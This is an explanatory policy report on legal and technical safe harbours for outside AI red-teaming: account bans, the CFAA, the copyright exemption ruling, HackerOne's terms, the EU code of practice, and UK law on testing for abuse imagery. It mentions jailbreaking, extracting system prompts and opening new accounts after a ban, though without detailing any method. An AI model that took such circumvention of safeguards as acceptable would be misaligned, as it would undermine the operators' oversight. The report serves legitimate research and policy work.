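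Starting with six people still has practical advantages. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, reported that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that developers and assessors had no common technical standards. METR might struggle to staff a team of 60, which would also give more people access to secrets that criminals would like to steal. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and, in a separate incident, probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A small team can develop such tests before a larger one relies on them.

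Krell prefers the arrangement to having none, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. Six people can't certify a whole company as safe, as he says, but they can check particular claims. METR found serious weaknesses in the February report with less access than it has now. METR told Reuters that its report will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). A list of the systems and incidents the team didn't have time to examine would be among the most useful parts of that report.

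## Legal protection and legal duties: safe harbour and the EU code

An evaluator inside an AI company works under an agreement about what to examine and publish, but someone who attacks a released model from an ordinary account has agreed only to the terms of service, which usually forbid the attack. Researchers have asked AI companies and the US government to protect this kind of work, with partial success. The EU's code of practice for AI developers contains a stronger promise of protection, but it probably covers only evaluators a company has accepted.

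### What an uninvited tester risks

The most likely penalty for researchers is losing their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, had tested whether Midjourney's image generator copied protected work. Midjourney banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, but the company banned those too and kept the subscription fees. A ban also stops any other research the person was doing with the same model.

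Anyone who breaks the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company can sue them as well as close their account. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed other people's rights and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation or in ways that exceed it. Many violations are also crimes. It isn't clear how the law applies to a jailbreak, since the person has a valid account and only types text. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but it defines that research as work on security flaws. The bug bounty company HackerOne (2025) objected in comments to the US government that the policy does not explicitly protect AI red teaming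 for other harms. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will produce racist answers may therefore have less protection than someone who tests whether its users' passwords can be stolen. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so it doesn't stop a company from suing.

Copyright law is a less obvious threat. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software can be copyrighted, and researchers worried that getting past a chatbot's filters might violate the section.

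The bans are much better documented than the risk of a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues don't describe an AI company suing a safety researcher. Their example from generative AI is OpenAI's 2024 attempt to get a New York Times copyright suit dismissed, partly by alleging that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to build its case. The two companies were already in court, so this is weak evidence that academics risk being sued.

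Even a small risk of being sued can change what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues discussed this informally with others in the field and heard of researchers who waited for someone else to go first, chose milder topics, or shared their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. They acknowledge that their sample is skewed because it leaves out people who never started this kind of research.

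### The two halves of a safe harbour

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

The first promise is a legal safe harbour, under which the company would not sue researchers under computer misuse or copyright law, and would waive the parts of its terms that forbid the research. If somebody else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid disrupting them, stay away from other people's data, and report flaws promptly. They would keep details of the flaws secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

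The second is a technical safe harbour, meaning that the company would make reasonable efforts not to suspend or restrict the accounts of these researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this:

- **Review beforehand.** Universities or nonprofits would approve researchers and give them access through the institution's own API keys. The institution would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.
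- **Review afterwards.** A suspended researcher could appeal, and the company would explain its decision and restore accounts it had closed wrongly.

Both promises would cover any output that the usage policy forbids, including hate speech and dangerous instructions, as long as the research is legal. Longpre and colleagues also insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Researchers would have very little security if a company could withdraw the safe harbour whenever a finding embarrassed it.

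### Would criminals claim to be researchers?

Longpre and colleagues argue that the protection would not cover criminals who claimed it, because it would depend on what people did, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards. Someone who broke the law, or used a jailbreak for fraud instead of reporting it, would not qualify.

That answers the legal half well. A company that promises not to sue honest researchers can still sue a fraudster, and terms of service deter few criminals.

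It is less convincing for the technical half. A company that sees an account extracting instructions for a biological weapon has to act at once, because if the person is dangerous, an investigation a month later comes too late. Klyman and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell researchers from malicious users, and that someone may have to review an exemption in advance. For the most dangerous subjects, advance review is clearly better than review afterwards. For research on bias or copyright, where one more bad answer does little harm, an appeal after a suspension would usually be enough.

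Longpre and colleagues point out a weakness in advance review. If companies select the institutions, they can leave out those that criticise them. The researcher access programmes already have this problem, and having a university handle the paperwork doesn't remove it.

### Why the copyright exemption failed

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions to section 1201. In the 2024 round, a petition asked for an exemption for research on generative AI. According to Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the council (an industry group) and a group of academics wanted the exemption to protect good-faith research into AI "trustworthiness", not just security or safety.

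The Register, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended against the petition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the research probably didn't break section 1201. The research would break this law only if a barrier "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, as a password does, and the researcher avoids, bypasses or disables it. The Register applied both tests to the three barriers that the petition's supporters had described.

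| Barrier | Does it control access in the legal sense? | Do the researchers circumvent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | Yes | No, because a new account has valid login details, even if the company had banned the person |
| Limit on the number of requests | No, it only requires users to hold back | Probably not, since spacing requests out is closer to obeying the limit |
| Filters, system instructions and refusal training | No, because a nearly endless variety of prompts gets through | Probably not, because nothing showed that the system processes a jailbreak differently from other prompts |

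The Register also found no example of research that section 1201 had stopped. The supporters cited a study that left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of its main experiment, partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. But the obstacle was the suspensions, which an exemption from copyright law would not have prevented. As evidence against the exemption, she quoted Longpre and colleagues, who had written in their argument for a technical safe harbour that legal safe harbours "still do not prevent account suspensions".

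She had another reason for refusing. An exemption for something already lawful might imply that similar conduct without an exemption was illegal.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, supported an exemption. It agreed with most of the legal analysis, but thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden system instructions could be circumvention, because developers train models not to reveal them. The Register disagreed.

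The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The rule, the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), took effect on 28 October 2024 and lasts three years.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the reasoning behind the refusal as good news. That seems right, since a researcher threatened under section 1201 can now cite the Copyright Office's view that jailbreak prompts are unlikely to violate it. But the opinion rests on a record the Register called thin in places, and a court could disagree. The opinion covers online services that a company runs, and it does not excuse breaking into a login system.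 The Register also found that section 1201 did not apply to people who open new accounts after a ban, but added that she was not approving of them.

The next round has begun. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives deadlines of 24 August 2026 for new petitions and 7 December for supporters' first comments. Exemptions renewed in this round will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

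### What companies have promised

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024. They found evidence of an appeals process for suspensions only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their policies. Where companies offered a legal safe harbour, it nearly always covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, and left out jailbreaks and harmful answers. OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the paper.

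A year later, Klyman and colleagues still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The table combines their findings with later information about Anthropic from CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

| Company | What it offered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal protection for security research, research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, academic work on model safety | Unclear which activities qualify |
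| Anthropic | A policy on reporting security flaws, and paid bounties for universal jailbreaks | Researchers must do the minimum needed to prove a flaw and give notice before publishing |
| Google | Legal protection for security research | Excludes wider safety research |
| Meta | Legal protection for security research | Meta alone decides who acted in good faith |
| Cohere | Permission to stress-test and attack its API, with proper disclosure | No explicit legal promise |

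Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. That is reasonable for an unfixed flaw, and much less restrictive than the secrecy rules of its jailbreak bounty. But a bounty is a poor substitute for a general safe harbour, since it protects only people who accept the company's terms and study the subject it chooses. Companies outside the survey also distinguish security research from other research. IBM (2025), for instance, defines the research covered by its safe harbour policy as testing security flaws.

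### Reporting flaws, and HackerOne's standard terms

Researchers with legal protection still need somebody to report flaws to. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group that included software security specialists, proposed standard report forms and a coordinating body, much as Majumdar and colleagues did. It also proposed that researchers follow agreed rules of conduct and that developers run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and include a safe harbour. If a jailbreak worked on four companies' models, the researcher would send one report instead of negotiating with each company's legal department.

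On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published standard legal terms called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts them recognises good-faith AI research as authorised and agrees not to take legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorised work. The terms explicitly cover unintended outputs and ways to get round a model's safeguards, which older safe harbours usually left out.

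Under HackerOne's guide, a company shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides can't agree, they should look to established standards and best practice. The company also can't withdraw protection after the event. However, the guide names no independent referee for cases where the two sides also disagree about the standards.

The framework has three practical limits. Each company has to opt in, whereas HackerOne applies its older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default. Adopting the terms doesn't expand the list of systems that researchers may test. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If an airline builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model, the airline can promise not to sue, but it can't stop OpenAI from closing the account of someone who attacks the model directly.

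HackerOne's announcement doesn't name any company that has adopted the terms. It lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has accepted the new safe harbour. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment. The announcement also doesn't mention account suspensions, so researchers may get the legal protection Longpre and colleagues wanted without the technical protection.

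### What EU law requires after release

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against cyberattacks.

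Article 55 does not give outsiders a right to test anything. Longpre and colleagues note that the developer must describe its "internal and/or external" adversarial testing to the EU. This wording allows a company to do all its red teaming itself.

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Measure 3.5 of its safety and security chapter covers monitoring after release. Signatories must collect information about what their models can do, how they behave and what effects they have. The suggested methods include bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and evaluations run by the wider community.

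Under the same measure, companies must give an "adequate" number of independent outside evaluators adequate free access to:

- the version on the market that is most capable in the area of risk being studied;
- that version's written reasoning, where it exists;
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as one without refusal training, if the company has one.

A company can provide the access through an API, on its own premises or on hardware it supplies. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and may set stricter criteria and security rules for the version with fewer safeguards. It doesn't have to provide this access for a model that qualifies under the code as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

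Free access to a model without its safeguards would be a big improvement on the credit programmes. The word "adequate" weakens the code, which sets no minimum number of evaluators, so a company could argue that two are enough.

The code also contains a safe harbour. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results, so it can neither sue them nor ban their accounts. To qualify, evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public, or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the danger. That limit is about six weeks, roughly half the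 90 days that Longpre and colleagues gave as the usual period.

On paper this is the strongest protection any of the large developers has accepted. But the promise seems to apply only to evaluators admitted under the measure, so a student who attacks the public chatbot uninvited can't count on it. The code also concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Southen's research into copied images would not clearly fall under any of them.

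### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 3.5. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk, but it has to show compliance another way and has made none of the code's promises to evaluators.

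Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model for that purpose. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

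These powers are for enforcing the Act, not the code. If a signatory closed an evaluator's account in breach of Measure 3.5, the Commission could consider that when judging whether the company was complying with Article 55, but the evaluator would have no obvious way under the code to get the account back. The Commission's investigation of Grok's images falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

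### When the test is itself a crime

No company can promise a tester immunity from criminal law. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be illegal in some countries, even as part of red teaming, particularly with image and video generators. They recommend that governments provide clear rules and, where appropriate, safe harbours for this work. They note that guaranteeing such protection may require legislation.

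Sexual images of children are the clearest example. In England and Wales, it is a crime under the Protection of Children Act 1978 to make an indecent photograph of a child, and the Act also covers realistic computer-made images. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce such an image makes none if the model refuses. But a test that reveals a serious flaw in the safeguard may also be a crime, because it produces the image. Keeping the image as evidence can be a further offence.

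This leaves a gap in testing where a failure would do great harm. Researchers can study the text of requests and refusals, or use legal images to look for related failures, as the Reuters reporters did when they tested Grok with photos of themselves. Neither method reliably shows what the model would produce if every safeguard failed.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise particular organisations, such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for their ability to create child abuse material. The provision also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government said it would bring together experts in AI and child safety to design safeguards, including secure handling of the material and support for the people who have to look at it.

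The provision protects named organisations, whereas the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed would protect anyone who follows the rules. The restriction is sensible here because offenders would certainly try to claim a research defence that was open to anyone, and the images do harm even when nobody publishes them. The drawback is that independent academics can't use the provision without authorisation.

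Authorisation also doesn't require a developer to test its model or let anyone else test it. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued in response to the proposal that testing should be compulsory. This is a strong argument, because the developers least interested in safety are the least likely to ask for permission to test.
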